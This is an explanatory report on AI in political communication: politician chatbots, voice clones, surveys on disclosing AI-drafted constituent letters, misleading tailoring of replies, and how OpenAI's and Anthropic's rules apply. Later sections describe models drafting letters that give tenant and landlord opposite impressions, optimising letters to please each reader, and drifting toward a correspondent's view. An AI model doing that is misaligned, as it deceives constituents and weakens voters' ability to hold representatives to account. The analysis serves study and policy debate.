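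OpenAI did not accuse the bot of misstating Phillips's views. The website warned voters that some answers might be "wrong, incorrect, or shouldn't be said", but voters couldn't tell from this general warning which answers those were. The warning also does not settle who should be responsible for a false promise when the candidate may have had no part in making the bot.

Sewards's bot also ran on an OpenAI model, but he had consented to it and was not running for election at the time, so it would probably have satisfied both rules as OpenAI stated them in 2024. It would have broken the rule Delphi adopted after the suspension, which barred all political organisations and individuals from its platform. OpenAI said at the time that it would keep revising its policies, so an office planning a bot now needs to read the current terms of every company whose technology it uses.

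Such rules bind only a company's own customers. Matt Krisiloff, one of the super PAC's founders, asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source models, and the bot stayed up until Delphi itself disabled it. Enforcement was also inconsistent, as several imitations of Donald Trump were available in OpenAI's own store at the time.

Governments could set rules that apply to everyone, but British ministers have rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians, arguing that there is no reliable way to tell when AI has made something (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). This is a real obstacle with an anonymous clip, but it matters much less with a bot like Dean.Bot, which announced that it was AI, because the question there is whether the politician agreed to it.

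### When only the voice is artificial

A synthetic voice can speak a representative's own words rather than a model's. Jennifer Wexton, a Democratic congresswoman from Virginia, lost the ability to speak clearly to progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease. In 2024 the company ElevenLabs used recordings of her speeches to clone her voice. The Associated Press' *A neurological disorder stole her voice* describes how she types what she wants to say, arranges the text with a stylus and presses play. That July she used the clone to give what was believed to be the first speech of its kind on the House floor.

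In October 2026 Baroness Campbell became the first member of either house of the British Parliament to give a speech there with an AI voice, according to Disability News Service's *Disabled peer uses AI tech to recreate the voice* (2026). Campbell sits in the House of Lords, whose members are not elected. ElevenLabs' software recreated her voice from recordings made before 2012, when she began using a ventilator full-time. Since then she had spoken in the Lords partly in her own voice and partly through an assistant who read out her words. A Lords committee has allowed her to use the AI voice as a reasonable adjustment under equality law. In the speech she argued that disabled people should keep control of the health budgets that pay for their care.

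The software reads out text that each woman prepared, so it cannot shift her position the way a model's draft can. In that respect it is closer to Campbell's assistant than to AI Mark, although listeners may hear the same kind of voice from it as from AI Mark.

The delivery can still sound slightly wrong. Wexton's clone was trained on speeches, so it makes everything sound "like some big proclamation", which her sons dislike. Sewards thought his own recordings had made AI Mark too posh and too direct, and some callers thought it sounded angry when it couldn't answer a question. Tone of voice affects how strongly someone seems to hold a view, so a clone could make a mild opinion seem strong even when the wording is accurate.

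Both women have to prepare their words in advance. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Wexton told the House she could no longer give "impassioned impromptu speeches" in debates and hearings. A language model could compose replies on the spot, but then it would be choosing her words, and listeners could not hear the difference. The clone would also read out anything someone else typed into it, which is one reason Wexton's team let only three people use it.

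## How do voters react when told that AI wrote a reply?

Callers to AI Mark heard at once that an AI was speaking, but a constituent who gets a letter can't tell whether AI wrote it unless the office says so. Politicians seem to disclose this rarely. Suvanto and colleagues saw little sign that parliamentarians follow guidelines on disclosing AI use, and they considered many of the guidelines vague or even meaningless.

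*Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?* (2023), by Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, who also worked on Fu and colleagues' study of staff replies, reports the experiment closest to a constituent's situation. According to *Conversing with Congress* (2023), by the GovLab, a research centre that promotes new technology in government, each participant received four replies to a constituent's query. One was written by a person with AI support, one by AI under strong human oversight, and one by AI alone. The fourth was either an ordinary human-written reply or generic boilerplate. Participants rated the statement "the legislator can be trusted". The researchers told only some of them when AI had drafted a reply.

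Boilerplate replies did poorly, but all the AI-assisted replies raised trust, especially when a person was involved. Kreps and Jakesch concluded that letters written by AI with human oversight "may be received favorably", though they warned against overstating the results.

The finding is evidence that an AI-assisted letter can earn more trust than boilerplate, but weaker evidence that it does as well as a personal letter from an aide. Each participant saw four replies, while a real constituent gets only one, so boilerplate may have looked worse beside livelier replies than it would have alone. The text of The GovLab's article gives the direction of the results but not their size, and doesn't report separate results for people who knew about the AI and those who didn't. The GovLab was also an interested party, since its students were building a similar tool with a member of Congress.

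Kreps and Jakesch used GPT-3, which was prone to making things up, so they ran a second experiment comparing relevant, responsive AI replies with irrelevant ones. The GovLab's text doesn't report how much the irrelevant replies lowered trust. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with current models, which seldom write irrelevant letters but can still misstate the representative's position.

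Boilerplate is still a realistic comparison because many constituents get it. In written testimony to Congress, the political scientist Neblo (2025) listed automated responses among the methods that "are not satisfying constituents". But Neblo attributed the problem more to how citizens and officials see representation than to a lack of capacity. If that is right, quicker and better-worded replies won't fix much. The GovLab similarly worried that AI might improve people's opinion of politicians without making politicians more willing to act on what people tell them.

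### Speeches and campaign materials

People are much more hostile to AI in politics when pollsters ask about it without showing them anything it wrote. For Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, 5,023 US adults considered seven situations in June 2025 in which they would learn only later that AI was involved.

| What AI did | Would feel worse | No change |
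|---|---|---|
| Helped write a candidate's speech they had liked | 71% | 25% |
| Decided whether they got a loan | 57% | 35% |
| Wrote a news article they had felt informed by | 56% | 36% |
| Made a painting they liked | 49% | 48% |
| Recommended a promising medical treatment | 45% | 41% |
| Answered them in customer service | 41% | 53% |
| Created a song they liked | 38% | 58% |

Only 3% of the people Pew asked would like a candidate more for using AI to help with a speech. They reacted worse to this than to AI deciding on loans, even though wrongly refusing someone a loan does more direct harm. People presumably object to something besides the risk of a bad outcome. Perhaps they expect a speech to come from the person giving it. If so, the customer-service figure may be a better guide to casework, where someone with a late pension mainly wants the pension. A policy letter is probably closer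 to the speech, but Pew didn't ask about letters on either casework or policy.

The 71% also doesn't measure how strongly people would react, since someone who would think slightly less of the candidate counts the same as someone who would be disgusted.

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports a smaller penalty. In May 2026, the polling firm asked 1,000 US adults how they would react if they discovered that a campaign had used AI to write its website, advertising and canvassing scripts. Of these, 44.7% said they would be less likely to support the candidate, including 23.8% who would be much less likely. Another 44.3% said it would make no difference, and 11.0% said they would be more likely to support the candidate. Verasight says a plurality would penalise the candidate, but that group's 0.4-point lead over those who said it would make no difference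 is far smaller than the poll's margin of error of about three points.

The gap between the two polls may have several causes. Most people probably don't imagine that candidates write their own websites, so learning about the AI lowers their opinion of the candidate less. Verasight also asked about support, and a voter can like a candidate less and still prefer her to her opponent. The polls used different panels almost a year apart, so some of the gap may be unrelated to the wording.

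Verasight also found that 73.7% think campaigns should always have to disclose that they used AI to write, edit or generate messages. Another 9.9% would require it only for images, video or audio, and 8.0% only for misleading content. More than nine in ten therefore want disclosure in some form, but only the 73.7% would want it on a plain-text letter that gives the representative's position correctly. The share rises to 81.7% if the letter is misleading. Taken literally, the question also covered using AI to correct punctuation, though I doubt many respondents had that in mind.

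### Disapproval without much of a penalty

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, may help explain these answers. In April 2024, they asked 1,199 Americans to each judge nine of 15 ways campaigns use AI. People said AI writing worried them in 62.9% of responses and called it a violation of norms in 55.1%.

But 53.8% were also worried about AI transcription, and 53.4% thought it violated norms. Since it's hard to see what is improper about software typing up a recording, much of the objection to AI writing is probably a general unease about AI in campaigns rather than a view about who should write a politician's words. News coverage may contribute to this unease. Of 3,333 articles about AI in US elections that the researchers analysed, 64% dealt with deception and under 9% with routine operations or voter outreach, so some respondents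 may have been thinking of deepfakes.

People were more worried about campaigns automating their interactions with the public (67.7%), almost as worried as they were about deceptive robocalls. A politician's chatbot may therefore bother voters more than an AI-drafted letter does.

In June 2024, Jungherr and colleagues tested whether deceptive use of AI lowers people's opinion of a party. They told some of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents that one party's candidates had used AI to deceive voters. People objected even when it was their own party, but they didn't rate the party any lower, and statistical tests ruled out a substantial drop in any of the three groups. An earlier experiment suggests that people blame the technology instead. Among those who read about AI deception by campaigns, 38% supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who read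 nothing.

If deepfakes don't damage a party, an AI-drafted letter about the rent cap probably won't either. But the researchers measured favourability towards parties, which is close to fixed in the United States. A single legislator could lose standing with her constituents while her party's rating stayed the same, particularly if the letter was addressed to them personally.

### A chatbot from the other side

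A later experiment did find that AI damaged opinions of the organisation using it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain in February and March 2026. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk to them about it. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform participants or change their minds.

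The table shows how much the chatbot changed the average rating on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Negative view of the organisation behind it | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Threat to one's freedom of opinion | +0.19 | +0.27 |
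| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The effect on willingness, in the last row, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the effects on acceptability and on the organisation are moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Willingness may have held up only because people were already reluctant to talk to an opposing campaign, whether through a person or an AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch still warn that an organisation that counts how many people use its chatbot could see steady numbers while its reputation gets worse.

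In Britain, using a chatbot worsened views of the organisation by about 0.63 points when the aim was to inform and by about 0.33 when it was to persuade, apparently because people already disliked being persuaded. This was contrary to the study's hypothesis that people would mind a chatbot most when it was trying to persuade them. The American results showed no significant difference. A reply to a constituent is supposed to be informative, so the larger British effect may be more relevant.

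The experiment probably overstates the penalty for letters for other reasons too. The campaign contacted people who hadn't asked to hear from it and disagreed with them on an issue they cared about, whereas the tenant who thanked his representative for the rent cap wrote first and agreed with her. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch leave open whether the penalty would apply to a campaign that people agree with.

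The effect also depended on what people already thought of AI. In both countries, each extra point on a seven-point scale of how risky AI seemed added 0.20 points to the effect on avoiding campaigns in future. By that estimate, there would be almost no effect on an American whose perceived risk was two points below the average, and about twice the average effect on an American two points above it. A representative's office writes to both kinds of people, usually without knowing how risky each person thinks AI is.

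### Help with decisions

Some voters object to AI having any part in a representative's work. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 how far they supported "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions". On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan. Almost half of the British respondents chose the lowest answer, even though the question's wording presupposed that the decisions would be better.

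Letting AI or robots make decisions for politicians was even less popular, at 1.40 in Britain and 2.21 in Japan. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let AI help parliamentarians. Pickering and colleagues also found more support on the British right, but no such pattern in Japan. They excluded about a quarter of British respondents for incomplete answers, so the averages may miss some people with no firm view.

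Someone could oppose AI advice on how a representative should vote but not mind AI writing the letter that explains the vote. But a constituent who learns that AI wrote the letter may suspect that it also chose the position. They would be right if the representative had never considered the question and the letter stated the model's guess.

### What disclosure does to the sender

The most extensive evidence on disclosure comes from outside politics. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants judged people such as supervisors, subordinates and professors on tasks ranging from communications to analytics and art. People who disclosed using AI were trusted less across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

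Schilke and Reimann attribute the fall in trust to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who liked technology and thought AI accurate reacted less strongly, but their trust still fell. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

Pew's question about the speech also described finding out afterwards, so it may overstate what a candidate would lose by being open from the start. It also means that an office can't assume silence is free. Suppose disclosing costs an amount of trust *d*, exposure costs a larger amount *x*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. Then, counting only trust,

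silence costs less on average if q × x < d, that is, if q < d / x

If exposure is twice as damaging as disclosure, staying silent does less expected damage as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. For one private letter the chance is surely much lower than that. But one leaked prompt, like the time stamp that Representative Luna's office left in its amendment summary, can cast doubt on everything an office has sent. The relevant chance is therefore the chance of ever being caught, which grows with every letter. Whether the office owes constituents a notice is a separate question, more about honesty than tactics.

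A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examines what people object to. In an experiment with written scenarios, and again in a replication, disclosing AI use made the behaviour seem less typical, then made the person seem less committed and less authentic, and so lowered trust. Disclosure may hurt politicians more than managers. Suvanto and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Valgarðsson and colleagues which found that citizens value authenticity in politicians more than competence or even integrity.

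University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* says it is unclear whether the penalty for disclosing AI use will shrink as AI becomes more common. If part of the penalty exists because using AI seems unusual, that part should fade once most offices do it. But a constituent who wanted a sign that the representative had bothered to answer might still be disappointed.

### What disclosure does to the letter

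People who learn that a writer used AI can think less of the writer without thinking less of the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which a label saying that the creator had used AI made the creator seem less qualified and less hard-working, but didn't change trust in the quality of the writing. The same review describes other experiments in which disclosure also lowered opinions of the text. In one, people preferred AI-written answers to human ones until they learned where the answers came from.

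The best test with political text found that labelling a message as AI-written had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of about 0.1 points compared with no label and about one point compared with the human label. Chance could explain either difference. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. Nearly all those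 who saw the AI label believed it, so they weren't ignoring it.

Older people were an exception to the average result. The message labelled as AI-written persuaded them less than the one labelled as human-written. This could matter to an office that hears mostly from older constituents.

For an office, the useful comparison is between an AI label and no label, because an office won't normally label its other letters as written by a human. Readers don't necessarily assume that a human wrote an unlabeled message. In July 2024, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. A constituent who already suspects that AI wrote a reply has less trust to lose when a label confirms it.

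Still, a letter from a representative is harder to separate from its sender than an argument for paying student athletes, which readers can judge on its merits. If the letter reads "I voted for the cap because I thought tenants needed time," readers have to take the representative's word for her reasons. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more personal, though they didn't test any.

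The wording of a notice may matter too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no notice about AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of trust from the one-line version. Both notices made people check sources more often. That could be useful in a letter, since a constituent who looks up the representative's vote may catch a mistake that the aide missed.

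People don't necessarily want the form of disclosure they penalize least. In *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) mention focus groups whose members wanted more than a bare label when AI had done substantial work. Their short review also includes an advertising study in which disclosure sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The experiments they reviewed used American, Dutch and British samples, so the penalty for disclosure may differ elsewhere.

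A bare label also leaves readers to guess how much the AI did. Gallegos and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true ones written by humans, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. Kreps and Jakesch's participants responded best to AI replies with human involvement. Voters would probably respond better to a notice saying that an aide had checked an AI draft than to "written by AI", provided that the aide really had checked it.

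### Why don't the studies agree?

The studies disagree partly because they compared AI with different things. As an invented example, suppose constituents gave a representative the following trust scores out of 100.

| Reply | Trust |
|---|---|
| Form letter | 40 |
| Personal letter from an aide | 60 |
| AI letter, not disclosed | 62 |
| The same AI letter, disclosed | 52 |

The undisclosed AI letter scores slightly above the aide's because Röttger and colleagues found that readers gave AI-assisted writers a little more trust when they didn't know about the AI. With these figures, a study that compared the disclosed AI letter with a form letter would find 12 points more trust in the AI letter. A study that compared it with the undisclosed AI letter would find 10 points less, and one that compared it with the aide's letter would find 8 points less. Kreps and Jakesch's comparison with boilerplate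 resembles the first study, and Schilke and Reimann's experiments resemble the second.

An office should compare an AI reply with what it would otherwise have sent, which varies by constituent. A man who joined a mass campaign on pesticides would have got a form letter, so he may be pleased with an AI reply that answers the point he added at the end. If a woman wrote three careful pages about her brother's care home, an aide might have replied personally, and she could resent learning that AI wrote the reply instead. An office that uses AI for both may gain trust with the first constituent and lose it with the second.

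Reactions also seem to depend on whether people have read an actual text. People who answered Pew, Verasight, and Pickering and colleagues had to imagine the practice, as did those who rated Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's chatbot, so they had little to judge except the idea of AI in politics. Kreps and Jakesch gave people replies to read, Gallegos and colleagues gave them a message, and both found a milder reaction or none. I think having a text to read explains a good deal of the difference, but the comparison isn't clean, because the studies that provided one also asked about different things.

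People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Someone can sincerely tell Pew that they would like a candidate less for using AI, then forget about it by the time they vote. Jungherr and colleagues found that disapproval did not change party ratings, which fits this explanation, although party loyalty could explain it equally well.

Finally, a campaign wants something from the voter, while a constituent who writes in usually wants something from the representative, sometimes urgently. For that constituent, the main advantage of AI is getting a faster reply, or getting one at all. None of these experiments seems to have made anyone wait for an answer, so they leave out the benefit that might do most to offset dislike of AI.

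### Votes, later letters and accuracy

None of these studies measured how anyone voted, or whether people who learned that AI had written a reply contacted the office again. The closest measures are Verasight's question about support and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's question about avoiding campaigns, but both record only intentions. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, set out to study effects on political behaviour, but their example concerns AI in the messages people send to politicians, not in the replies.

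An office could measure later contact itself by adding a notice to a random half of its AI-assisted replies and counting how many recipients in each half write again within six months. If 20% normally do, it would need about 900 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. An office that answers 500 constituents a week could send the 1,800 replies in under a month. Detecting a fall to 18% would take about 6,000 people in each half, or roughly six months of mail. The result could be ambiguous, because a constituent who doesn't write again may have given up on the representative or may have got what he wanted. A short survey of both groups would help to tell which.

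The researchers also didn't ask about fidelity. Gallegos and colleagues asked whether a message was accurate, but the message didn't speak for a politician, so it couldn't misstate one's views. Kreps and Jakesch asked whether the legislator could be trusted, but a letter that misrepresents her can still earn trust if it is warm and to the point. The pollsters didn't ask whether people would still mind AI if the text gave the politician's position correctly.

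The 71% in Pew's survey may object for different reasons. If they fear that AI will misstate the candidate's views, better checking should reassure them, at least once they hear about it. If they think a candidate ought to do the work herself, even a faithful AI draft will put them off, and perhaps a speech by a human ghostwriter should too. The research on disclosure mostly points to the second objection, since a lack of commitment or authenticity has little to do with misstating a position. But Schilke and Reimann found a smaller penalty among people who think AI is accurate, so accuracy probably matters too.

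A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of inaccuracy. Researchers would show each participant a representative's voting record and then one of four letters. The letter would be written by either an aide or AI, would either match the record or misstate it, and would be labeled with its author. If people trusted the representative less after an accurate AI letter than after an aide's letter that got her vote wrong, offices would gain little public trust by making their AI drafts more accurate.

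## What if serving the representative means misleading the constituent?

A letter can match the representative's record and do exactly what she wants but still leave the constituent with a false belief. Suppose the representative who voted for the rent cap has privately decided to oppose an extension, and would prefer that the tenant and the landlord not find out before the next election. Her office could mislead them in four ways.

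| What the office does | What the letter contains | What the reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses some true facts and omits others | To the tenant: "I voted for the cap", with nothing about the exemption she proposed | She backed the cap without reservation |
| Stays vague | To the tenant: "Tenants will be on my mind when the cap expires" | She will support an extension |
| Gives opposite impressions | The same sentence to the tenant, and to the landlord: "The cap was only ever temporary" | Each man thinks she is on his side |
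| States a falsehood | To either man: "I have not decided how I would vote on an extension" | He might still persuade her |

Every letter leaves things out, and a tenant who asks how his representative voted doesn't need the history of every amendment. An omission misleads when the missing fact bears on the question he asked. This tenant asked about an extension, and the representative's attempt to narrow the cap suggests how she would vote on one.

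The representative may have a decent reason for being vague, such as keeping room to bargain, but she could openly decline to answer. If she says "I won't take a public position until the hearings are over," the tenant knows he has no answer, whereas "Tenants will be on my mind" encourages him to assume the one he hopes for.

An aide who checks only one of the two letters that give opposite impressions will find nothing to correct, because the deception comes from sending both. A rough test is to imagine the two men swapping letters. If each would be surprised by what the other's letter implies about an extension, the office has told them different things. The claim that the representative is undecided is false on its own, but only she and the people she has confided in can know that.

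### How senators explain one vote to two sides

US senators were giving different explanations to different constituents long before language models could write their letters. In *Explaining Explanations*, Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015) asked how members of Congress keep winning re-election when voters often disagree with them. They suspected that part of the answer was how members explain their votes.

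In 2007 the Senate was debating a broad immigration reform, which failed when supporters lost a vote on cloture, the motion to end debate. The researchers arranged for each of the 100 senators to get two letters from constituents, one for the reform and one against. All letters on the same side had the same wording, so differences between a senator's two replies were probably responses to the writer's position.

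Senators replied to opponents as often as to supporters and were equally likely to tell both how they had voted, but the rest of the letter depended on which side the constituent was on. A senator who had voted for cloture would admit this to an opponent of the reform, but was more likely to mention support for spending more on border security. A senator who had voted against cloture would tell a supporter of the reform about efforts to reunite families and admit more skilled workers. Grose and colleagues call this "compensating", and found that most senators tailored their explanations in some way.

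In a second experiment, members of the public read randomly chosen examples of the senators' replies. They were more likely to support a senator who added positions they would like than one who only explained the vote. After reading a tailored letter, they also often misreported how the senator had voted, even though the letter stated the vote.

The two experiments don't show how many real constituents the senators misled. The readers were not the people who had written to the senators, and immigration may suit this kind of letter because a politician can easily favour both tighter borders and more visas. Still, the second experiment shows that readers can misremember a vote even when the letter states it accurately, and checking the letter against the record would not catch this.

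One can also defend these letters. If a senator who voted for the reform really did want more border security, a constituent who opposes the reform and learns this knows more about the senator than the vote alone would show. Grose and colleagues find it "somewhat troubling" that readers misperceive positions so easily, but they also note that the senators did not hide their votes and were, in a strategic way, trying to reason with people who disagreed.

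Most of this is selective emphasis if judged by wording alone, but it comes close to giving readers opposite impressions. The office may not have intended that effect. A fair test of a letter has to consider both what it states and what readers take from it.

### When every letter can be different

In 2007 an office could keep one form letter for supporters and another for opponents, but tailoring a reply to each person took a lot of staff time. A language model removes most of that work if the office is willing to send drafts that nobody has read closely.

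It also allows much finer tailoring. Suppose the representative's record on housing contains ten true and relevant facts, and a letter has room for three. There are 120 possible selections, all of them accurate. Using details from constituents' own emails, a model could pick a different three for a pensioner who lets out her late mother's flat than for a student whose rent has doubled.

An office, or more likely its supplier, could go further and optimise the letters to please the recipient. Röttger and colleagues had a model produce ten drafts and choose the one that exaggerated least. The same method would work with a program that predicts which draft the recipient will like most, and there would probably be more commercial demand for that program than for one that reduces exaggeration.

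Outsiders would find this kind of tailoring harder to expose. When an office had two form letters on immigration, a journalist who obtained both could print them side by side. If all 500 letters differ, no two of them are the office's official versions, and the office can attribute any contrast to the questions the constituents asked. That explanation will often be true, because individual letters can usefully answer the point each person raised, which form letters did badly.

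Tailoring may also happen without anyone in the office deciding to do it, since models can drift towards the view in the letter they are answering. A representative accused of telling people what they want to hear could then sincerely deny having intended it.

### What do the developers' rules allow?

Most offices will use a commercial model, so the developer's rules partly determine which of these letters they can get. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Models don't always behave as these documents intend. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

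The first of five core values in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is faithfulness to human intent. Developers direct the model within OpenAI's limits, and users direct it within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In a legislator's office the user is usually an aide, and the constituent has no place in this hierarchy because constituents don't give the model instructions.

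Under the new Spec, models should approach questions objectively by default, but a user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. An aide can therefore request a letter that argues for the rent cap. The model should not assume the aide wants such a letter merely because it thinks he would like it.

OpenAI's honesty value, as Newsroom America summarises it, covers the model's own knowledge, actions and uncertainty. It isn't obvious how this applies to a letter in which the representative is speaking. Care, another of the five values, comes closer to protecting the constituent because it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant professional norms. But if most senators tailor their letters, tailoring may itself be the professional norm.

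In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) barred models from producing content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views" of particular people or demographic groups, and users could not override this. OpenAI allowed persuasive writing for a broad audience. In one example, a user asks for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model should refuse, but may offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him personally.

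This rule probably still applies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to it in the updates up to August. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the October version similar in practice to its predecessor.

A reply to a constituent is always aimed at one person, so the question is what counts as designed to manipulate. Explaining a vote to a tenant who asked about it surely doesn't, but using the fear of eviction he mentioned in his email to keep his support probably does. The senators' letters fall between these, since the staff apparently chose facts to suit the reader but didn't exploit a weakness. OpenAI's older examples don't settle such a case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle hard choices.

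In 2025, OpenAI's usage policies also prohibited political campaigning, including "the generation of political messaging at scale". Congressional staff have permission to use ChatGPT for official work, so ordinary correspondence presumably doesn't count as campaigning, but sending five hundred letters a week, each optimised to please its reader, might.

Anthropic sets a stricter standard of honesty for Claude's own statements. Claude should not tell even white lies or create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. It may choose what to emphasise, but should generally avoid deliberate vagueness. Writing a persuasive piece on request doesn't count as lying, because the user knows Claude isn't giving its own opinion. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz compares this to playing devil's advocate or another character.

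The aide understands that arrangement, but the tenant doesn't and reads the letter as the representative's sincere word. In a different part of the constitution, Anthropic lists not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf among the standards of a good professional. A "principal" is anyone whose instructions Claude acts on, including the aide. Anthropic also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people.

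Anthropic's standard of political even-handedness mostly limits what Claude volunteers. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer its own opinions. It should also be willing to make the best case for views it doesn't hold. A Democrat and a Republican should therefore both be able to get a forceful letter from Claude, without the other side's arguments added.

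Applied to the rent cap, the two sets of rules give roughly these results:

| What the office wants | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A letter to the tenant that omits the failed exemption | Allowed if the aide asks for it | Allowed as ordinary advocacy, unless the aim is to deceive him |
| A vague answer about an extension | No clear rule | Discouraged in Claude's own answers, but no clear rule for letters it writes for others |
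| Opposite impressions for tenant and landlord | Barred if the letters are designed to manipulate, assuming the 2025 rule still applies | Barred as deceiving third parties, if Claude knows about both letters |
| "I have not decided", when she has | Unclear, since the false statement is hers | Barred if Claude knows it is false |

How Anthropic's prohibitions apply depends on the information the model is given. If the aide asks for the tenant's letter on Monday and the landlord's on Tuesday in separate sessions, each request looks harmless on its own. The model also has no information that the representative has made up her mind unless someone provides it. The developers' rules are therefore least effective at preventing letters that give constituents opposite impressions, which is also the practice that easy tailoring changes most.

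### Should the tool simply do what the representative asks?

The best argument for obeying the representative is that she has the authority to decide what is said in her name. Voters chose her to speak for them and can remove her, whereas nobody elected OpenAI or Anthropic. If a model softens her attack on a landlords' association, or adds a reservation she didn't ask for, it replaces her judgment with a company's.

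OpenAI accepts much of this. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it explains that if its models decided what to obey based on OpenAI's view of the social good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The October 2026 Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency and risks paternalism.

The argument is stronger because so many offices use the same few models. An aide who objects to misleading letters affects one legislator, but a developer's rule about what counts as misleading could affect hundreds at once, and people in politics often disagree about what is misleading. A supporter of the cap may find it misleading to call the policy temporary, while an opponent may find it misleading not to. Even a developer that tried to be neutral could err consistently in one direction on such cases,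 as the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested did when they polished people's posts.

Refusals would also affect legislators with less staff more. If software declines to write a letter, a US senator can ask an aide to write it, but a state senator in South Dakota with no full-time staff would have to write it herself.

Finally, constituents can find out the truth in other ways. Votes are public, and opponents have good reason to publicise them. People also increasingly ask chatbots about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that users rarely asked Claude whom to vote for, and more often asked things like where candidates stood on an issue. But only about 0.5% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and someone who already has a signed letter from his representative has less reason to check.

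The weak point in this argument is "within the law". A politician who misdescribes her own record to a constituent is usually breaking no law, so a tool that obeyed every lawful instruction would write that she won the exemption. Defenders could reply that the lie is hers and the tool is no more responsible than a typewriter. However, unlike a typewriter, a model that has been given her voting record can check the sentence against it.

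### Can voters judge someone who agrees with all of them?

The case for the constituent also starts from elections. Suppose 1,000 people write to the representative about extending the cap, 600 for it and 400 against. If they know her position, those who disagree can vote against her over it. If her letters persuade all 1,000 that she agrees with them, neither side has that reason to vote against her, and her re-election doesn't show whether they want the cap extended.

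Misleading constituents about the representative's position undermines the argument from authority. She can claim to speak for voters because they chose her, but their choice authorises her position only if they had some idea of what it was. A company that helps her hide her position is helping to prevent voters from judging it, so it is not deferring to their judgment.

The usual remedies also work less well against private letters. An opponent can answer a lie she tells in a speech, but the tenant doesn't know that the landlord got a different letter, and the opponent hasn't seen either one. Grose and colleagues' second experiment suggests that even disclosure in the letter may fail, since readers often misremembered a vote the letter had reported.

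The harm depends on how many voters get such letters. Most people never write to their representative, and they form their opinions in other ways, so tailored letters alone are unlikely to decide many elections. Senators' staff were already tailoring replies by hand in 2007, so AI would extend an old practice, perhaps by a great deal. Anyone who objects to a model doing this should also object when an aide does it.

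The argument also doesn't establish that developers should be the ones to prevent it. A model that tried to enforce accountability would have to decide which omissions matter to voters, and the other side doesn't want a company to make that judgment. The argument more clearly supports a narrow duty for the model not to state as fact something that the record it is working from contradicts. This duty leaves the representative free to choose her position, reasons and tone, and requires very little political judgment from the developer.

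### Settling the rest inside the office

The office can see all its letters, so it is better placed than the model to deal with selective emphasis, vagueness and opposite impressions. The simplest method is to put the same short paragraph in every reply on the subject. For the rent cap, the office would use it to report the vote and the failed exemption, and to say openly that she is not announcing a position on an extension. The model could tailor the rest of each reply. If the office also put the paragraph on her website, the tenant and the landlord could each see that the other had received it. Testing the system with paired letters would then show whether the tailored text still gives the two men opposite impressions.

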